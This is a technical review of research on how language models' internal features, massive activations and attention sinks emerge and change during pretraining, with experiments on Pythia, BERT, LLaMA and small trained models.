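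Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. Many of the most important features at 4 billion tokens were still important at the end, but others mattered at only one of the two checkpoints. Detectors for particular tokens tended to fade, while features for grammatical categories gained influence. In OLMo-1B, new features of this kind kept appearing up to 3 trillion tokens, long after accuracy levelled off at around 33 billion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, separate features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages, especially those written in Latin script.

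These results are consistent with the agreement neurons in Pythia-1B settling early. The core of those neurons was in place by step 18,000, or about 38 billion tokens, and the crosscoder has no checkpoint between 4 billion tokens and the end of training. A feature that appears in that interval could have formed in the first few percent of it or near the end.

Shares also don't show the size or direction of an effect. A feature that helps agreement early and harms it equally later would have the same share at both checkpoints and look stable. A few features matter at 1 billion tokens and at the end of pretraining but hardly at all in between. Bayazit and colleagues find most of these hard to interpret, and three checkpoints are too few to tell whether the features really disappeared and returned.

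### Which directions affect the output

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, asked how much of a layer's activity is enough to preserve a model's predictions. They studied seven models, including three Pythia sizes and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints and six layers each. Instead of sparse autoencoders they used four standard ways of splitting activations into components, such as singular value decomposition. Each component i gets a weight z_i between 0 and 1, and an optimiser looks for weights that minimise

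preservation loss + λ Σ z_i

The preservation loss can measure either how well the weighted components reconstruct the activations or how closely the model's predictions match the originals when the model runs on those components.

| Aim | Share of total weight kept | Reconstruction error, as a share of variance | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
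| Preserve the predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

The weights chosen to preserve predictions capture almost none of the variation in the activations, yet the model loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of that variation evidently has little effect on the model's next-token predictions. The exact contrast depends on the setup, because the same λ can be a stricter penalty under one loss than under the other.

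The small remaining effect on predictions grew over training in the Pythia models but shrank in EuroBERT-210M, a model that fills in missing words. Despite the title, Bernas and colleagues don't estimate when any concept becomes sufficient. They also don't follow individual components across checkpoints, so the study can't show whether the important components stay the same.

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders learn to reconstruct activations, so many of the features they find may describe variation that hardly affects predictions. Tracking studies that count how many features appear and disappear give those features the same weight as the few that the model relies on. Bayazit and colleagues avoid this problem for one task by focusing on features' effects. Weighting each appearance or disappearance by the feature's measured effect on the loss would extend the idea to text in general.

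## Massive activations: the few very large channels in Pythia

Massive activations may have distorted the feature counts in Pythia-160M, but researchers can also track throughout training the few channels that carry them. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the three largest channels in the finished Pythia-410M were already the three largest by about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. Their lead over the other channels kept growing until training ended.

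### A definition that fails for small models

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude after the same layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the median magnitude is about 0.2 and the largest is about 2,600. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values after a layer, and at most four of them are massive. These occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

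Sun and colleagues changed these four values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%.

The two thresholds don't work for small models. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues point out that a few values in Pythia-14M stand apart from the rest but stay below 100, and the largest is only 83 times the median at the end of training. The ratio reaches 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. Because fixed thresholds would make massive activations seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues track the largest value in each layer, whatever its size. But every layer has a largest value, so this definition can't identify a layer without a massive activation.

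### Outlier dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) had already found unusual channels in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The paper identified them from the weights of LayerNorm, the step that rescales a layer's output and then applies a learned gain and bias to each channel. It called a channel an outlier dimension if both its gain and its bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two such channels. Setting the two channels' 48 LayerNorm weights to zero raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53 nats, while doing the same to two random channels raised it to 2.31.

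To see how such channels emerge, Kovaleva and colleagues pretrained a smaller BERT and saved it every 2,000 steps. After about 50,000 steps, one channel's gain and bias began to diverge gradually from those of the other channels. The loss began to fall at about the same time. But Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, note that the learning rate's warm-up also ended then, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

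Puccetti and colleagues examined public checkpoints from a longer BERT-base run of two million steps. The same two channels were the outliers at every checkpoint, but removing them did not clearly hurt the fine-tuned model until after step 80,000. Nearly all the early damage came from removing one of the two.

They also found that the outlier channels in BERT-base take larger values at tokens common in the training data. To test whether token frequency causes outliers, they trained a smaller BERT three times from the same initial weights, each time on differently prepared text. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

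| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common tokens almost eliminated the effect of removing an outlier, as the frequency explanation predicts. But reducing the number of separators, which are also very frequent tokens, increased the effect. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. The experiment is suggestive at best, because there was only one run per condition and the replacements also made the text less coherent.

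It's also unclear whether the result applies to massive activations. BERT's outlier dimensions are unusual for most tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few. Sun and colleagues used a standard definition of outlier channels and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which carried massive activations.

### The growth curve

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the max-to-median ratio in all 188 layers of nine Pythia models at a series of checkpoints, averaging over ten passages of text. The untrained models have no massive activations. In the middle layers, the ratio rises quickly at first and then more slowly until the end of training. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaks early, typically within 60,000 steps, and then declines. In Pythia-1B, the ratio peaks early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 and rises steadily in layers 4 to 15.

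One formula with five adjustable parameters fits both patterns:

```
r(t) = A · exp(−κx) · log x + K,   where x = τt + t₀
```

t is the training step, A sets the height of the curve, and K is the level it eventually approaches. τ stretches time and t₀ shifts it. The logarithm produces the slowing rise, and the exponential eventually pulls the curve down at a rate set by κ. The average R² is 0.984, so the curve accounts for 98.4% of the variation over training in an average layer. Averages for individual models range from 0.93 for Pythia-14M to 0.996 for Pythia-1.4B.

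The curve peaks when x log x = 1/κ. Suppose τ is 1/10,000 and t₀ is 1. If κ is 0.1, the peak is at an x of about 5.7, or about step 47,000. If κ is 0.02, the peak comes at about step 165,000, after Pythia's training has ended, so the layer would show only a steady rise.

The formula implies a peak for every layer because the fitting procedure required κ to be positive, but nobody has observed a peak in most middle layers. Five parameters also give the formula a lot of freedom to match a smooth curve, so a close fit is limited evidence for it, and the formula doesn't identify a cause. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues could predict K fairly well from a model's architecture (R² of 0.85 on held-out layers), but they could hardly predict τ (R² of 0.06), which largely determines when the peak comes. All the layers come from nine similar models, so even the result for K may not extend to other architectures.

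The ratio can also rise while the massive activation shrinks. If the largest value falls from 200 to 180 and the median falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the ratio rises from 200 to 300. McClendon and colleagues observed this in layer 5 of a 51-million-parameter model they trained for 40,000 steps. The largest channel's value peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising to about 400. (They took the median over the channels at one token, while the earlier study took it over all tokens.) The steady rise in Pythia's middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the massive activations themselves kept growing. The ratio also doesn't show which channel holds the largest value.

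### Three channels from step 4,000 onwards

McClendon and colleagues ranked the channels by their magnitude at the attention sink. This is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention even though it carries little content.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | original | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
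| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The three Pythia seeds have no top channel in common, as chance would predict. Two random sets of three from 1,024 channels would share a member less than 1% of the time. The two smaller models share channel 399, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but with so few runs this could easily be luck. The number of sink channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also vary with the seed.

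In the original Pythia-410M run, the same three channels hold the top three ranks from about step 4,000, or 8.4 billion tokens, to the end. Selecting the top three at step 4,000 gives the same set as selecting them from the final model, so the result doesn't depend on hindsight. The top three were also the same across ten unrelated passages, so measurement noise is hardly a concern.

Lower ranks are less settled. The ranking at step 8,000 correlates with the final ranking at only about 0.5 to 0.7, and a channel that ranked fourth for a long time later collapsed.

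In the 51M model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. Pythia's largest channel settled at close to the same step, but the 51M model uses much smaller batches and had seen only about 0.25 billion tokens by then, 1/34 as many as Pythia. The timing may depend more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of text, though comparing two such different models isn't enough to establish this.

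After the identities of the top three channels were fixed, their share of the squared length of the sink token's vector rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training. The other channels shrank at different times, while the top three grew and then declined slightly. McClendon and colleagues also measured the largest gap between neighbouring ranks among the top 15 channels. In Pythia-410M, neighbouring channels were nearly equal in size at first, but by the end one was about 17 times as large as the next. The ratio of the largest channel to the median had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, so a study that tracked only that ratio would have missed most of this later change.

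Ablating these channels one at a time understates their combined effect. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three reduced the average share of attention going to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The toy model with two interchangeable neurons had the same kind of redundancy.

### Why single channels become so large

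A transformer would work equally well with a rotated residual stream, so there is no obvious reason for large values to be concentrated in single channels. A large feature in a random direction would be spread over all the channels. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 channels, a vector of length 1,000 in such a direction would typically change each channel by only about 31.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the activations were in a few channels. Kurtosis is the average of the channel values' distances from their mean, each measured in standard deviations and raised to the fourth power. It is 3 for a bell curve, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. If one channel has a value of 100 and the other 1,023 follow a bell curve with a standard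 deviation of 1, excess kurtosis is about 840.

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, because it treats each channel separately. Replacing it with a version that has a single gain for all channels didn't remove them. Limited numerical precision was another possible cause. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with the same fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every block. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values appeared along the axes used inside the blocks, while kurtosis in the stream itself was almost exactly 3. When each block had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished and performance was still unaffected.

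This left the optimiser Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its updates depend on which axes the model uses. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates don't depend on the axes. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

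Adam is only one of the causes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) varied both the optimiser and the architecture in 125-million-parameter models. SOAP, the alternative optimiser, applies Adam's scaling along axes that it learns during training. The paper's version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, reached when all channels are equally large.

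| Kurtosis, averaged over layers | Adam | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard blocks, with normalisation layers | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Modified blocks, without them | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Either change greatly reduces outliers, and the two together almost eliminate them. A lower learning rate also reduces them.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1.4 billion parameters, using Muon, an optimiser that doesn't scale each weight separately. They also gave every normalisation layer a single gain and added matrices next to the input and output embeddings to spread large values over many channels. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,819 for Adam, and average benchmark scores were nearly the same (41.4 and 41.5). Excess kurtosis was between 67 and 1,575 in versions that used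 Muon without the full set of changes, so replacing the optimiser alone wasn't enough. A model with all the changes stayed free of outliers through a trillion tokens.

These experiments better explain why large values are concentrated in particular channels than why the sink token's vector is long. A model could have a very long vector at that token and still have low kurtosis if the length were spread over all the channels. The results fit the differences between seeds, because Adam treats all channels alike at the start, so the initial weights and the order of the data presumably decide which ones become large.

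### Growth against weight decay

McClendon and colleagues also asked what limits a channel's size. A channel gets its value from the weights that write to it, one row from each attention and MLP output matrix. If w stands for all of these weights together, AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, updates them at each step by

```
w ← w − η(g + λw)
```

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient after Adam's scaling, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Squaring the length of both sides and dropping the tiny η² term gives the change in squared length:

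```
change in ‖w‖² ≈ 2η‖w‖² (G − λ),   where G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²
```

G is the rate at which the scaled gradient lengthens w, as a fraction of w's current length. The weights grow while G is greater than λ and stop growing when G equals λ.

Two assumptions turn this into a formula for the peak. The channel's magnitude m is taken to be proportional to ‖w‖, and the push along w, which is G‖w‖, to vary as a power of the magnitude, c·m^q. At the balance point c·m^q equals λ‖w‖, so

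```
peak m ∝ λ^(−1/(1−q))
```

McClendon and colleagues ran the 51M model with the decay λ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The peak scaled approximately as λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. This corresponds to q = −1, which means the push weakens in inverse proportion to the channel's size.

The exponent of −1/2 was measured, not predicted, because q could have been adjusted to match any power law. But q = −1 also implies that while decay is negligible, ‖w‖² should grow by the same amount at each step, so ‖w‖ should grow with the square root of time. It did so before the peak, which is good evidence for this part of the model. Stronger decay also made the peak come earlier, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of λ, but four values of λ are too few to distinguish this from other decreasing curves.

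The clearest causal evidence comes from restarting the 51M model near its peak, with and without decay. All the runs kept the optimiser's internal state and used the same batches in the same order.

| Continuation | Median channel magnitude |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | kept rising |
| Weight decay, constant learning rate | fell by 11% |
| Weight decay, falling learning rate | fell by 18% |

Weight decay therefore causes the general decline in this model, and a falling learning rate strengthens it. At a constant learning rate, the massive activation only levelled off, so the evidence is stronger for typical channels than for the largest one.

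At λ = 0.1, the length of the largest channel's weights grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined, so decay doesn't work simply by shrinking those weights. The activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, which, multiplied by the lengths, gives a drop in the activation from about 45 to 37. If the weights were still growing, G was still greater than λ, so the activation's peak can't coincide exactly with the balance condition in this run. McClendon and colleagues don't explain why the same weights produced less activation. Perhaps the neurons that feed the channel became less active at the sink token.

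Adam's scaling also helps keep large channels large. In Pythia-410M, the unscaled gradient would lengthen their weights at a rate of only about 0.0001, far below the weight decay strength of 0.01. After scaling, the rate is above 0.01 for the large channels and near zero for randomly chosen ones. Scaling produces large updates from small but consistent gradients. A gradient that is always 0.0001 becomes an update of about 1, whereas one that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 averages out to almost nothing.

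### Effects that all large channels share

McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights writing to the massive-activation channel and resumed training. The channel's excess shrank faster than that of a random channel with equally large weights. This doesn't establish that training regulates the massive activation in a special way, as it first seemed to, because equally large weights don't produce equally large activations. The difference in magnitude alone could explain the result.

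They then compared two changes that increased the sink token's root-mean-square (rms) magnitude by the same amount. One doubled the largest channel, and the other scaled the 16 largest channels together. Within 300 steps, training had removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, although the first change had distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much. For a small random channel, the figure was about 20%. Training therefore seems to respond to the vector's overall length. The 16 channels presumably include the largest, however, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of the massive activation. Scaling only the 2nd to 16th largest channels would show whether training still removes the excess when the massive activation is unchanged.

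Other traits that seemed peculiar to the largest channel are also common among large channels. Its LayerNorm gain is low, at 0.69, but the top eight channels all have gains between about 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of 1.25 for the rest. Magnitude also rose and then declined in all 98 sizeable channels of layer 2 and in 382 of the 398 in layer 5.

A third comparison is less convincing. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that a long vector at the sink token weakens the gradients that collect there. If only total length matters, the gradient's size multiplied by the token's rms should stay constant whichever channel is removed. The product was 0.94 without the largest channel and between 0.89 and 0.95 without other large ones. But removing the largest channel changed the rms by only about 5%, less than the spread among those values, so any special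 role for that channel would have been hard to detect.

All these controls require other channels of similar size for comparison. The 51M model has them, but fully trained Pythia models don't, because their few largest channels are much larger than the rest. The massive activation may be just one of many large channels early in training but have a distinct role later.

### Which large channels survive

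Nobody has explained why some large channels in Pythia-410M survive while others collapse. McClendon and colleagues compared the ten largest channels at the end of training with channels that were in the top 40 at step 16,000 but later lost more than 80% of their magnitude. The scaled gradient supported both groups about equally. On the text used for the test, the gradient would have shrunk one of the survivors. Across seeds of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the number of survivors was also unrelated to how much attention the sink received.

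It is also uncertain whether another channel would take over if training suppressed one of the largest. McClendon and colleagues expect that one would, citing differences between seeds. Those differences show that the largest channels vary between runs, which doesn't mean that another channel would take over within a single run. When they set the weights writing to the 51M model's largest channel to zero and resumed training, the same channel grew back, but those runs lasted only 200 to 300 steps and nothing prevented the channel from recovering.

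McClendon and colleagues intervened during training only on the 51M model, which saw two billion tokens, fewer than the 2.1 billion Pythia-410M had seen by step 1,000. For Pythia, they could only analyse saved checkpoints, and they report the early lock-in in detail for just one run. Ranking the channels at every checkpoint of the other seeds would show whether step 4,000 is typical and provide many more surviving and collapsing channels to compare, without any new training.

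## When attention sinks appear in pretraining

The three channels that dominate Pythia-410M from about step 4,000 reach their huge values at the attention sink, which is usually the first token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models to find out when sinks form. In their standard setup, sinks appeared within the first 5% to 10% of training. Hardly any appeared when a head's attention weights no longer had to add up to one.

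### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head gives a score s to every token it can see, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. Lowering all the scores doesn't help, because only the differences between them matter. Suppose a head looks for apostrophes and can see five tokens:

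| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (no apostrophe) | 0.20 each |
| −10, −10, −10, −10, −10 (no apostrophe) | 0.20 each |
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 (no apostrophe, sink at the first token) | 0.93 on the first, 0.02 on each of the others |
| 4, 0, 8, 0, 0 (apostrophe third, sink at the first token) | 0.98 on the third, 0.02 on the first |

Without a sink, the head writes an equal-weighted average of irrelevant tokens' value vectors into the residual stream. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, attending to it as a sink cuts the head's output to about a twelfth. When an apostrophe appears, its higher score outweighs the sink's and the head works as usual.

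*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar head in Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends to the start-of-text token unless the previous token is an apostrophe, and the paper found that the start token has the shortest value vector. The first token is a convenient place for a sink because it's the only token that every other token can attend to.

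### When sinks form

Gu and colleagues give each head a score α, the average weight that the tokens of a sequence put on the first token. They then count the heads above a threshold:

```
α           = (1/T) Σ_i A(i, 1)
sink metric = share of all heads with α > 0.3
```

A head's sink score is the average attention weight that tokens give the first token, usually measured over 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would score only 0.07. A head has a sink if its score exceeds a threshold, though the paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose one. By this metric, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, and 91% still do when the input is random tokens. Sinks also occur in Pythia-14M.

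Their own models had about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained for 20,000 steps of a million tokens each. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after one to two billion tokens, and grew stronger as training continued. By the end, 18.2% of heads had one. Pythia learns subject–verb agreement after a similar amount of text, though the models are too different for a close comparison.

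A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and left them weaker, even with extra steps to compensate. Batch size had no effect. With the same number of steps but a much smaller dataset, sinks didn't form, and a further check suggested that overfitting wasn't the reason. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks emerge once a model has trained effectively on enough data. Weight decay complicates this:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
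|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 15.2% | 18.2% | 41.1% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 0.01% |
| Validation loss (nats) | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 5.24 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the number of sinks but made the model slightly worse. Effective training may be necessary for sinks to form, but their number isn't a reliable measure of model quality.

The layout of the training data and the choice of loss can both move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, sinks at that position became more common (27.0%). When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second. It also moved to the second or third position if the same token always appeared there. The sink could form on any of the first few tokens if the model wasn't trained to predict them and each could attend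 to all the others.

Barbero and colleagues found that a model can come to depend on a particular token. They trained 120-million-parameter models with a start token fixed at the first position, and about 91% of heads formed a sink there. Removing the token at test time eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats. In a model trained without a fixed start token, about 65% of heads formed a sink on whichever token came first.

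### Removing the sum-to-one rule

If sinks form because attention weights must add up to one, they should disappear without that constraint. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. A head with no relevant token to attend to can then give every token a weight close to zero.

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Validation loss (nats) |
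|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 60M | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, 60M | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights divided by their sum, 60M | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax, 1B | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, 1B | 2.5% | 3.10 |

The plain sigmoid models' weights were rescaled to add up to one only when calculating the metric. In the third row, sinks returned when the sigmoid weights had to add up to one again, so the exponential function in softmax isn't the cause. The plain sigmoid models also had no massive activations.

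### A place for unused attention

The most direct evidence about what sinks do comes from giving the model a substitute. Gu and colleagues added one learned key to every head and fixed its value vector at zero, so attention paid to it contributes nothing. If s* is the extra key's score, the weight on a real token becomes

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s*) + Σ_i exp(s_i))

and the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. After training, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. Massive activations disappeared, and the loss was 3.72 nats, against 3.73 for the standard model. Adding a learned value vector without a key left the sinks almost unchanged, at 17.5%.

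Fixing the extra key's value at a large vector instead of zero moved the sink back to the first token. The model seems to need a key that attracts attention and a value that adds almost nothing. In Llama 3 8B, the first token has both. Its key has a small norm but points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which gives it a high attention score.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the same idea with a proof that softmax models need sinks for a class of tasks in which the output depends on a trigger, somewhat like the apostrophe in Gemma.

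### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a broader benefit, which is to help keep tokens' representations distinct. Attention averages information across tokens, and doing this over many layers can make their representations too similar to tell apart. Heads that use a sink slow this mixing because they pass little information between the other tokens.

They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another after many layers. Roughly, the bound multiplies the attention weights along each path from the first token to the second, then adds up the products. With a weight of 0.20 at each of three layers, a path contributes 0.008. With a weight of 0.017, which ordinary tokens have in the sink example, it contributes about 0.000005.

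To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. It spread much further without the start token. But removing a fixed start token badly damaged their own small models, so the change may have spread further in Gemma partly because the model was working outside its normal conditions.

Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, sinks appear in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Their 120-million-parameter models had almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and more when trained on longer ones.

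A later experiment casts some doubt on the role of text length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. With sequences of up to 256 tokens, 42% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% for sequences of up to 4,096. When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted towards the loss, the share fell to 13%, although over-mixing should be worst at late positions. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when predicting from nearby words. However, they tested on randomly sampled sentences, and if these were short, they covered positions where the model had never had to predict anything.

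### Gradients that pile up on the first token

Chen and colleagues start from what happens during training. Backpropagation, which works out how each activation should change to lower the loss, sends its signals back along the same attention weights that carried information forward. If a_ts is the weight that token t gives token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t, the gradient at token s's value vector is

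∇v_s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token an attention weight of 0.9, and their gradients are equal, the gradients reaching the first token add up to 900 times one token's gradient. Real gradients partly cancel, but in models from 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token's attention input was still typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink.

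The normalisation layer before attention divides the token's vector x by its root-mean-square size, rms(x), which limits the gradient that passes back through the layer:

‖∇x‖ ≤ max|γ| · ‖g_y‖ / rms(x)

where γ is the layer's learned gain and g_y is the gradient at its output. Making x ten times larger lowers this limit to a tenth, while the layer's output in the forward direction stays practically the same. Chen and colleagues therefore see massive activations as a way to weaken the gradients that a sink collects. Their theory explains what massive activations might be for once a sink exists, not why the sink forms.

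It predicts that weakening those gradients by other means should shrink massive activations and leave the sinks in place. To test this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector v by

φ = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. Short value vectors, like those at a sink, shrink the most, and so do the gradients that pass back through them. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours fell from 40 to 5.6. The massive activations became much smaller, and the sinks remained. The same happened to the activations and sinks at one billion parameters.

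This change also shrinks the values in the forward pass, so they trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model in which it affected only the gradients. The result was similar. This is good evidence that gradients on the value path influence the size of massive activations, although the altered gradients also change how the value weights learn, which could have other effects.

The modified 1-billion-parameter model did about as well as the original on standard tests. It was better at finding a fact among several similar ones in a long text, with 74% accuracy at 1,024 tokens compared with the original's 68%. Results on some harder retrieval tests were mixed.

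### Do massive activations cause sinks?

In trained models, massive activations and attention sinks are closely linked. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found that the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives both jump at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how massive activations could lead to sinks. When a few channels dominate a vector, normalisation makes all the others tiny, so the result is nearly the same whatever the text. Every head then has a fixed key that its queries can learn to match.

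Ablation supports this. Removing Pythia-410M's three largest channels together lowers the sink's share of attention by 0.08, whereas McClendon and colleagues found that removing random channels had almost no effect. So this model does use its large channels to maintain the sink. But that doesn't show that a model needs massive activations to form one, and the experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that it doesn't:

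| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced with a function of each channel alone | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The two changes to normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations, but sinks stayed common. Training only on late positions produced far fewer sinks but made the largest activation ten times as big. Training for 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the share of heads with a sink to 63% while halving the largest activation.

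Massive activations are therefore one way to form a sink, and models whose architecture prevents them learn to form sinks another way. The result for late positions fits poorly with the gradient explanation, because fewer sinks should mean less gradient to weaken. The remaining sink heads might still collect a lot of gradient, since the gradient also depends on how strongly later tokens attend to the first one. Measuring gradients in that model would settle the question.

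### Why the first token stands out

Li and colleagues trace the sink to a difference that exists before any massive activation appears. The first token can attend only to itself, while a later token receives an average of several value vectors, and averaging reduces variation. For example, the mean of 100 independent values has a tenth of the standard deviation of one value. The first token therefore keeps an unusually high variance in each channel.

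In Llama 2 7B, this difference activates a "super neuron", number 7,890 in layer 1's MLP block, which has exceptionally large input weights. Its output vector is concentrated in a few channels, including channel 2,533. By layer 2, after normalisation, that channel's value at the first token is about 260 times the average.

They then created a sink at index 10 by stopping the token there from attending to earlier tokens. Increasing the variance of that token's attention output also made it a sink, but simply lengthening the output vector did not. The two interventions that worked also created sinks in Llama 3 8B.

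These experiments are convincing evidence of how a sink arises in a finished model, but they don't show how the pathway formed during training. Sinks might have first formed in some other way and only later come to depend on the super neuron. Measuring the sink metric, the variance difference and the neuron's weights at Pythia's early checkpoints would show which came first.

Li and colleagues also trained 152-million-parameter models in which they normalised each head's output separately. This evened out the variance and suppressed the sinks, and the average validation loss over four seeds fell from 2.78 to 2.74 nats. But normalisation also scales up small outputs, so a head can no longer keep its output small by attending to a token with a tiny value vector. Sinks would then be useless for absorbing unused attention, which could explain their disappearance just as well as the evened-out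 variance could. Li and colleagues' sigmoid model also had weaker sinks, but it learned more slowly than the softmax model and ended with a higher loss.

### A separate stream for the answer

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests another possible cause of massive activations, that one residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, each with two streams, a scratch stream that layers could erase and a protected stream that alone determined the prediction. A large channel still appeared in the protected stream. In the larger model, it was 7 times the median channel, compared with 28 times in a standard model. Its value at the first token was 3.4 times its average over all tokens, and penalising writes to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.7.

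Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds massive activations wherever it reads out its answer, and that they probably have a function. The evidence for rebuilding is weak. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and channel 22 is the largest in both, so the large values may have been copied rather than rebuilt. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the largest channel was also about as large at the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it wasn't a typical massive activation. Each design was also tested with only one seed.

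### Models with gated attention

A gate gives a head a more direct way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by values between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = output · sigmoid(W x)

where x is the token's normalised vector and W is a learned matrix. They tested this in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

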